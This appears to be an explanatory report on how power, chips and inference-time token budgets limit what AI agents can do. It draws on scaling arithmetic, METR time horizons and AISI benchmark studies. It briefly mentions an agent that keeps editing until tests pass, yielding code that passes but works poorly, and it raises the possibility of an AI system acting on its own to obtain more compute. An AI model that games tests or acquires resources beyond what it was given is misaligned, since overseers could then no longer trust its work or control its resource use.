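# How Energy and Compute Limit What an AI System Can Do

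## How electricity becomes AI output

An AI system runs on chips that use electricity to do arithmetic. All software does, but the systems behind current chatbots and coding assistants need far more arithmetic than ordinary programs. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, finishing them would take about 400 million years. Producing an answer with the finished model takes much less computation than training it, but every new answer requires more. Chips, electricity, money and time therefore limit both how good a model a company can build and how much work that model can do.

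### Power, energy and arithmetic

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. One watt is one joule per second. Energy is the total used over time, which electricity bills list in watt-hours (3,600 joules each). Data centres are rated by power because they run continuously, while a single chatbot answer is measured by the total energy it uses. According to Ostrovsky, the average American household uses about 29,000 watt-hours a day, or a steady 1,200 watts or so. One gigawatt (a billion watts) therefore matches the average demand of some 830,000 households. Single AI sites are reaching that size. The first phase of one new Meta data centre, due by early 2028, has a planned capacity of 1.7 gigawatts.

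Arithmetic, like energy, is measured as a total and as a rate. The total is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The rate is FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. An accelerator chip is a processor built to do a very large number of these operations at once, and the most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia's A100, now an old model, has a listed speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by the watts it draws gives FLOP per joule, the amount of arithmetic the chip does with each joule of energy.

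A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a piece of text. During training, a computer runs the model over vast amounts of text and makes small adjustments to the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Inference is every later use of the finished model. A company has to divide its chips among training, inference and research. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies spend many times as much computation on experiments, abandoned approaches and unreleased models as on the final training run.

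### Why a token costs about two operations per parameter

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. imec's *What is your GPU* explains that models produce text one token at a time. In a calculation called a forward pass, the model uses all the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs another forward pass to produce the next token.

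Most of a forward pass is multiplication of tables of parameters by lists of numbers that represent the text. A tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. The computer multiplies each parameter by its input and adds the product to a running sum for its output. That makes six multiplications and six additions, or 12 FLOP. The ratio is the same at any size, so a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same ratio for many common types of layer, and MatX, a chip company, applies it both to the tokens a model reads and to those it writes. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, according to AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs*, because after each forward pass the computer must also work backwards to find how every parameter should change.

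Only the parameters a model uses on a token, called active parameters, count toward the computation for that token. Many large models have sections that work on only some tokens, so a model may store far more parameters than it uses in any one pass. With 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, and a 500-token reply takes 10^14. Ostrovsky gives the same figure, about 100 trillion calculations, for a typical chatbot response.

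The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the tokens before it. This hardly matters for short texts. For a model of 69 billion parameters reading 1,024 tokens, *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates 1.42 × 10^14 FLOP from the rule and 2.75 × 10^12 from attention, about 2% more. But the attention term grows with the square of the text's length, so for very long texts the rule's factor of 2 is a minimum. By the same formula, the two terms are equal at around 53,000 tokens, which is not long for a system working through a large body of code.

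### The accounting identity

These quantities fit together in one line:

tasks per second = (power × FLOP per joule × utilisation) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per task)

The top of the fraction is the useful arithmetic a site performs each second, and the bottom is the arithmetic one task needs. Watts are joules per second, so power times FLOP per joule gives a theoretical rate in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chips achieve. It is well below 100%, mostly because the chips sit idle while parameters arrive from memory.

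The number of tokens per task varies more than anything else in the formula. A chatbot's reply may take a few hundred tokens, but an agent takes many more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding code that runs the model repeatedly, executes its tool calls and feeds back the results. Each run adds both input and output tokens.

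This example of the identity uses round, hypothetical figures. A site draws 1 gigawatt, gets 10^12 FLOP per joule and runs at 30% utilisation, so it performs 3 × 10^20 useful FLOP each second. It serves a model with 100 billion active parameters on tasks of 1 million tokens, so each task takes 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The site completes 1,500 tasks a second, or about 130 million a day, using 185 watt-hours for each.

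| Term | Illustrative value | Tasks per second if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 gigawatt | 3,000 |
| FLOP per joule | 10^12 | 3,000 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 3,000 |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10^11 | 750 |
| Tokens per task | 1 million | 750 |

Each doubling has the same effect on output, but they differ greatly in practice. Doubling the power requires a second gigawatt of generation and the chips to use it. Doubling FLOP per joule requires better chips but leaves the site's electricity bill unchanged. Utilisation can double only once from 30%, because even at 100% the site would complete just 5,000 tasks a second. The two terms at the bottom have no such limit on improvement. A model half the size that did the same work would raise output as much as doubling the power, and so would a model that needed half the tokens. Because the terms multiply, gains compound, and doubling the top three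 terms while halving the bottom two would raise output 32-fold.

The FLOP per joule figure in this calculation must be based on all the electricity the site takes in, including cooling. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of the power in an AI data centre goes to the chips, so if the figure of 10^12 covered only the chips, the result would drop below 750 tasks a second.

The other caution, which matters more for the rest of this report, is that the identity gives the number of tasks a site can attempt, not the number it gets right. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model succeeds on 20% of some set of tasks with 1 million tokens each, and on 50% with 2 million. Doubling the tokens per task cuts attempts from 1,500 a second to 750, but successes rise from 300 a second to 375. If the success rate had risen only to 30%, successes would have fallen to 225. How the success rate changes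 with tokens depends on the model and the tasks, so it can't be calculated from the identity.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

People call an AI system more capable when it solves harder tasks, works faster, or runs in more copies at once. Extra computation can provide any one of these without the other two.

The example site completes 1,500 tasks a second at 1 million tokens each, or 1.5 billion tokens a second. If each copy of the model produces 50 tokens a second, 30 million copies are running at any moment, and each takes about five and a half hours to finish a task. For simplicity, these figures assume that the model writes every token.

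The site can run more copies. It then handles 3,000 tasks a second, but each task still takes five and a half hours and is no harder than before. This suits work that comes in separate pieces. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives the example of 1,000 maths problems that would each take a person one hour. METR counts them as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or many copies could share them out. Running more copies also doesn't make any single calculation faster. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* points out that if a forward pass takes one second and 1,000 of them run in parallel, the time per pass is still one second, not a millisecond.

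The second gigawatt can instead be used to finish each task sooner. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* models how an operator can spread each forward pass over more chips, so that the same model produces tokens faster but at a higher cost per token. If doubling the speed doubles the cost per token, the site still completes 1,500 tasks a second, but each finishes in under three hours. The parameters and the quality of the answers do not change. In the identity, the change appears as lower utilisation.

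The remaining choice is to give each task 2 million tokens instead of 1 million. The site still takes on 1,500 tasks a second, but each now lasts eleven hours. Some tasks that used to run out of tokens may now succeed. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Splitting such a job among many copies of the model does not work well. In METR's tests, agents work up to a limit on tokens and time, and staff then check whether the limit was high enough, so that they do not mistake a low limit for a lack of ability.

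The most widely used measure of task difficulty for AI is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the agent runs. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

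The scale is rough. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Length is also only one kind of difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' results useful.

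The three kinds of gain overlap. Many copies can solve a problem that one copy usually fails, provided something can identify the right answer. A faster system can complete a longer attempt before a deadline. Spending figures do not distinguish between these gains. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use of coding agents at $2,400 in October, at list prices, up 62% in a month. The increase could reflect more agents, longer runs, faster service or a more expensive model. The same document estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those needing four to eight hours. OpenAI's models also changed over those months, so the improvement cannot simply be attributed to the extra spending.

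This accounting leaves three questions open. The first is how far success rises as a system uses more compute and tokens per task, and where it stops rising. The second is what limits the supply of power, chips and money, and how fast each can grow. The third is whether AI itself can ease these constraints, either because progress in AI leads to better chips and more efficient models, or because a system acting on its own obtains a larger share of existing compute.

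## How extra computation at run time improves an answer

A trained model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, so extra computation can help only by changing what the model writes or which of its outputs the system keeps. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this test-time scaling in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, to distinguish it from methods that keep updating the model during use. An operator can use the extra computation for one longer attempt (serial scaling) or several separate attempts (parallel scaling).

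### Longer chains of reasoning

A model that answers immediately computes the first token of its answer in a single forward pass, which uses the same amount of arithmetic for a hard question as for an easy one of the same length. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, each token of those steps adds another pass, and later passes can use earlier results because they are now part of the text. Developers therefore train reasoning models, which write a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

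*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of extra computation on a task that needs no ingenuity. Models received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total of the numbers for the words they were then given. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps in a single reply. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 steps, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

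Longer chains of reasoning do not always help. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions. The researchers compared short and long chains only on problems where both occurred, because harder problems lead to longer chains. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right in 45% of its long chains and 22% of its short ones, while R1 did better with short chains, at 61% compared with 48% for long ones. On easy problems, all eight models did better with short chains.

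This shows how a long chain can drift when an early mistake stays in the text and later steps build on it. It doesn't prove that length causes the errors. A chain may run long because the model took a wrong turn early and kept trying to recover.

### Repeated sampling

The software usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same task can produce different answers. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which gives

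chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, 10 tries give a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63% and 500 give 99%. In one of the founding papers on repeated sampling, Brown and colleagues (2024) modelled how coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, grows with the number of samples.

If a model has a small probability p of solving a task on each try, it needs about 0.7/p tries for an even chance of solving it at least once. A task it gets right once in a million tries therefore needs around 700,000 tries, while a task it can't do stays unsolved however many tries it gets. A few hundred failures are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

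Extra tries help most on tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, but agents seem to nearly always succeed or nearly always fail at many real tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of an agent on a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if the runs had been independent. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours fit the same pattern, as it always failed a third of them.

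### Why the average follows a power law

A benchmark's average failure rate can fall with extra tries in a different pattern from the failure rate on any single task. If one try at a task succeeds with probability p, each extra try multiplies the chance that every try fails by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially. In a hypothetical benchmark whose tasks have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k tries is the integral of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1).

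| Tries | Failure on one task with p = 50% | Average failure, p spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% |

The right-hand column follows a power law, so making ten times as many tries leaves about a tenth as many failures. Easy tasks are solved within a few tries, so the remaining failures come increasingly from hard ones. After 100 tries, over 99% of the remaining failures come from tasks with p below 5%.

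More generally, if the density of tasks near a small success rate p is proportional to p^(a − 1), the average failure rate after k tries falls roughly as k^(−a). The even spread has a = 1. A benchmark with a larger share of very hard tasks has a smaller a, and at a = 0.3 each halving of the failure rate takes about ten times as many tries. If p is exactly zero for some tasks, the average failure rate can't fall below their share of the benchmark. The exponent thus describes how hard the tasks are for that model, which does not learn from one try to the next.

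### Voting

Coverage is only useful if the system can tell which answer is right. It can do this for a program with a thorough set of tests or a proof that software can check. Otherwise it needs another way to choose, and the simplest is to return the most common final answer.

If the right answer appears in 40% of samples and the most common wrong answer in 25%, a vote over enough samples will almost certainly be right. If the right answer appears in 25% and the wrong one in 40%, the vote will almost certainly be wrong, even though ten samples would contain the right answer at least once 94% of the time. Taking more samples makes the result more consistent, which improves accuracy only when the model's most likely answer is correct.

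Agarwal and colleagues found no strategy that was best in every case, but they recommend voting with every type of model they tested when compute is plentiful. Voting adds less delay than generating the same number of tokens in sequence, because the chains can run in parallel. Eight chains from QwQ-32B took 106,000 tokens in total, while the longest averaged about 18,000.

Beam search did much worse. It keeps several partial answers at once and extends those to which the model assigns the highest probability. Wider beams left accuracy flat or lowered it. For Qwen3-235B on the 2024 paper of the AIME, an American maths contest, beam search scored 33% and voting scored 83%, using nearly the same number of tokens. This is probably because the model's probabilities are a poor guide to whether its reasoning is correct, so a wider search only finds mistakes to which the model assigns a higher probability.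 The AIME sets have only 15 or 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but this gap is 15 problems out of 30.

The comparison does not resolve one disagreement with earlier work. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the best strategy depends heavily on the difficulty of the question, and that dividing a compute budget by difficulty can work better than using a larger model. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a strategy based on the type of model and the budget, but not on difficulty. They did not test search guided by a trained verifier, so they did not establish which strategy is best when such a verifier is available.

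### Search guided by a verifier

A verifier can score answers as well as pass or fail them. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates N answers, a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) scores each one, and the system keeps the top scorer. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers to a maths problem, and found that the upper end of the scores followed a bell curve. In that case the expected best score is

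μ + σE(N)

where μ and σ are the mean and spread of the fitted curve and E(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. E(N) is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before.

Search can make better use of the same samples by evaluating partial solutions. Li and colleagues' algorithm starts several partial solutions, completes each a few times, and uses the scores to estimate how good the best of many more completions would be. It then uses its remaining compute to complete the most promising one. It scored higher than best-of-N with the same total compute.

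An answer can score higher without being better. Suppose that 1% of a model's programs are correct, and that the tests pass every correct program and 1% of the faulty ones. A program that passes is right only about half the time, no matter how many programs the system generates. If only 0.1% of programs are correct, that figure drops to 9%. For passing programs to be reliable, the verifier must accept faulty ones at a rate well below the model's success rate, so harder tasks need stricter verifiers.

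When a verifier ranks the answers, more search can make the result worse. Suppose one answer in ten is right, and one in 10,000 is wrong but has a flaw that makes the verifier score it above any right answer. All other wrong answers score low. The top-ranked of 50 answers will very likely be right, but the top-ranked of 100,000 will very likely be one of the flawed ones.

| Answers generated | Chance that the top-scoring one is right |
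|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | practically zero |

At first the extra answers add correct solutions, but later they add mostly the rare wrong answers that the verifier overrates. Although the figures are invented, the same thing happens whenever a verifier makes such errors and the search is large enough to find them. Toby Ord of Oxford University argues in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that reinforcement learning, and to a lesser degree inference scaling, improves only some abilities, mainly those whose results a machine can check. He concludes that benchmarks have become less representative of other abilities.

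### Agents that test and repair

A coding agent combines these methods by writing a change, running the tests, reading the error messages and revising. Unlike drawing a fresh sample, revising keeps the parts of the failed attempt that work and uses information about what went wrong.

An agent can repair its mistakes only if it has information about what went wrong. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and judged that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than earlier ones, which tended to repeat the same failed action. The newer models still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to look for the relevant facts. Repair is also a form of search, so it can exploit gaps in the test used to check the result. An agent that keeps editing until the tests pass may end up with code that passes them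 but does nothing else properly.

### The half-life model

How much an agent gains by checking its work along the way depends on how failures build up over a long task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible account, a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. Success then halves with each fixed stretch of task, as a radioactive sample does with each half-life. If the half-life is h, an agent completes a task of length t with probability

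2^(−t/h)

Under this model, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. GPT-5 has a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, so under this model it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes.

If a task is four half-lives long, an agent has a 1/2 chance of completing each of the four stretches, so a whole attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)^4, or 1 time in 16. If the agent discovers failure only at the end, it needs 16 attempts on average, each with four stretches, for a total of 64 runs. If it checks after every stretch and repeats only the one that failed, it needs two runs per stretch on average, for a total of 8.

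| Method | Average stretch-runs, 4 half-lives | Average stretch-runs, 10 half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| Run every attempt to the end | 64 | 10,240 |
| Stop at the first failed stretch and start again from the beginning | 30 | 2,046 |
| Check each stretch and repeat only the failed one | 8 | 20 |

The drop from 30 to 8 comes entirely from keeping finished work, because an agent that stops at the first failure also has to check every stretch. The computation needed grows exponentially with the length of the task when the agent repeats whole attempts, but only in proportion to the length when it checks each stretch and saves finished work.

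The calculation assumes that checks are perfect and use no compute. If a check misses one failure in ten, an accepted stretch is right 91% of the time. The finished task is then right 68% of the time if it has four stretches, or 39% if it has ten. The agent also needs places where it can divide the task and a way to return to the last good state, which is possible after editing a file with saved versions but not after sending an email.

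A team from the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas took the idea to an extreme. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. Leading models had failed almost completely beyond five or six discs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate model call that received only the information for that move, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and a single rival has the rest, the vote is right with probability

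p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a one-in-three chance of finishing without an error. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The system also discarded badly formatted answers, since formatting mistakes often accompany reasoning mistakes. It completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models with no reasoning training.

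The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers defined the steps in advance, and a short ordinary program could have produced the same moves. The method also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. If a model gives the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move the other 60%, voting until one move leads by three votes picks the right move only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for asking once.

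### Is the failure rate constant?

Ord models a task as a series of parts that must all succeed, with an equal risk of failure per minute of human time and no recovery from a mistake. He offered the model as a rough fit, and some of the evidence never matched it. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but a constant failure rate predicts a factor of about three. People also succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, which under the model implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

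In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ = 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The fits gave a κ of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6, the chance of completing a task four half-lives long is 20%, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate. For a task a tenth of a half-life long, the chance is 84%, compared with 93%. Agents would therefore do better on long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones.

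*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a different explanation, which its author says fits the data about as well as the constant rate. It treats a task like a chess opponent whose rating rises with the task's length. In the standard form of such a model, an agent with 50% horizon h succeeds at a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which is also 20% at four horizons. The model treats a long task as a harder one without assuming that it consists of stretches that each have an even chance of success, so the saving from 64 runs to 8 does not follow from it.

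More fundamentally, a falling failure rate in these curves doesn't show that the rate falls within individual tasks. Zhao proves that many of the curves, including most of those that fit METR's data, could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, provided the rate differs between tasks. This is the same averaging effect that is behind the power law, since the long tasks that agents complete are mostly those with an unusually low failure rate. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

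Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. In METR's data the leading models did better than this. They typically succeeded on both runs about as often as on one run of a task an estimated 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Taken literally, this means the failure rate rises during a task, but it could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. The evidence is fragile because the result rests on assumptions that the data cannot test, and it disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. The work is also a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code.

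Sinha and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their running totals, lengthening the task without making its steps harder. They gave models one word per turn and did not let them write out their reasoning. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy on individual steps dropped as the task went on. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, but the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15.

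The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a flawless record, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models were no less prone to this, but past mistakes did not affect recent reasoning models. An affected model does worse when it retries failed steps with the failed attempt still in its record than when it starts fresh, so the saving in the half-life example shrinks. Meyerson and colleagues' system avoided the problem by starting every move with a clean record.

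## What happens to measured capability when the budget is raised

Most tests of AI agents stop an attempt once it has used a fixed number of tokens, so an attempt may fail only because it ran out of tokens. Researchers can check this by raising the budget and plotting the success rate against it, which gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score at that budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

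### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, which consists of jobs done by typing commands into a computer
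- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level maths problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which has specialist questions from many academic fields
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against criteria that doctors wrote

The researchers added earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, bringing the total to 12 models. Ten models had tried 71 short exercises in finding and exploiting security flaws. Five had tried The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

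The caps ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on The Last Ones. Each model made five attempts at every task. On the five main benchmarks, it made one set of five attempts with feedback on whether each submitted answer was right and another with only a neutral acknowledgement.

An attempt this long doesn't fit in a model's context window, the most text it can read at once. So whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary it wrote, a step called compaction. It could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software ended the attempt if the model kept giving the same one.

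An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, so the curves can't fall as the budget grows, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared success at their caps with success at the budgets that published tests usually allow. The last column below shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

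| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Cap, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

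Scores on TerminalBench rose only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by just 37%. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, not far below FrontierMath's gain. On HealthBench, a 625-fold increase added almost nothing.

The averages are rough. The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two more problems solved, and the newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. The paper's margins for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are also wide, at 10 to 11 points, probably because some models gained much more than others.

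AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports a much larger effect on software. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% as the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible because most of that range lies within the budgets that published tests already allow, while the paper's small gains begin where those budgets end.

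Even the usual token budget is uncertain, because TerminalBench limits attempts by time, not tokens. The limit varies by task from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours. The researchers estimated that these limits correspond to between 0.9 million and 7.3 million tokens, and they measured the 1.3-point gain from the top of that range. Since the median limit is only 15 minutes, that gain probably understates how much a typical published result would improve.

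On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget beyond the usual level added 15.5 points for models that were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points for models that were not. This fits the earlier point that extra attempts help most when something can identify the right answer. A user with a new question usually has no answer key, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

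Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve them.

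The table gives the paper's fitted differences between the oldest and newest models on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Short cyber exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
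| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving new tasks and from solving familiar ones more often. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could have made the efficiency savings look smaller than they were. However, the overall pattern was the same when the analysis included only tasks that every model could solve.

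Newer models needed far fewer tokens on the cyber exercises. A model that needs a quarter as many tokens, for example, can do with a budget of 2.5 million what previously took 10 million. But according to AISI's post, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### How the budget changes the cyber time horizon

AISI had already found signs of this in hacking tests it ran with the AI security company Irregular. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

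AISI later converted such results into 80% time horizons. For the best models tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Suppose that the horizon grows as a power b of the budget. A budget 20 times as large then gives a horizon 7 times as long when

20^b = 7, so b = ln 7 ÷ ln 20 ≈ 0.65

At this exponent, doubling the budget makes the horizon about 1.6 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 2.9 times as many tokens. Another recent model's horizon in the same analysis rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which gives an exponent of 0.6. Each exponent comes from only two points, so the horizon may not follow a power law between or beyond them.

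The 14-hour figure is particularly uncertain. When AISI described the test suite in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, the longest task was 12 hours, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI wrote then that without that cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. A 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in that suite, so it is extrapolated from the curve AISI fitted.

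The budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that rate also held for the past year's models, a trend 60% steeper would mean a doubling every 2.9 months. The steeper trend relies on the same extrapolation as the 14-hour horizon, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

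### Tokens and human working time

Longer tasks might need larger budgets because they contain more work. To test this, AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks. That minimum rose as a power of the time a skilled person would need, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. This means that when a task would take a person ten times as long, the minimum is about five to ten times as high.

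A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Other comparisons give steeper relationships. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, both in human time and in the reasoning tokens that questions of the same difficulty require. A horizon ten times as long in human time corresponded to about 15 times as many tokens. The exponent of 0.65 for AISI's cyber horizon implies a still larger increase.

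| What is measured | Increase in tokens for tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|
| Cheapest successful run, AISI | 5 to 10 times |
| Reasoning tokens, *Think Fast* | about 15 times |
| Budget for an 80% success rate, AISI's cyber tasks | about 35 times |

The rows cover different tasks and models, but part of the gap between AISI's two figures is expected. A budget just large enough for the run that uses the fewest tokens is too small for 80% of runs to succeed. If token use varies more between runs on longer tasks, the budget needed for an 80% success rate will grow faster than the minimum budget.

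AISI's minimum could bias the exponent in either direction. It leaves out tasks that no agent solved, so the long tasks that remain probably need little compute for their length, which would make the exponent too low. But short tasks usually have more successful runs to choose from, so it is easier to find one that used unusually little compute, which would make the exponent too high.

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. These token counts rise faster with task length than AISI's own fit does. Even with an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour week would take 40 times as many tokens as an hour, while the rule of thumb implies about a thousand times as many.

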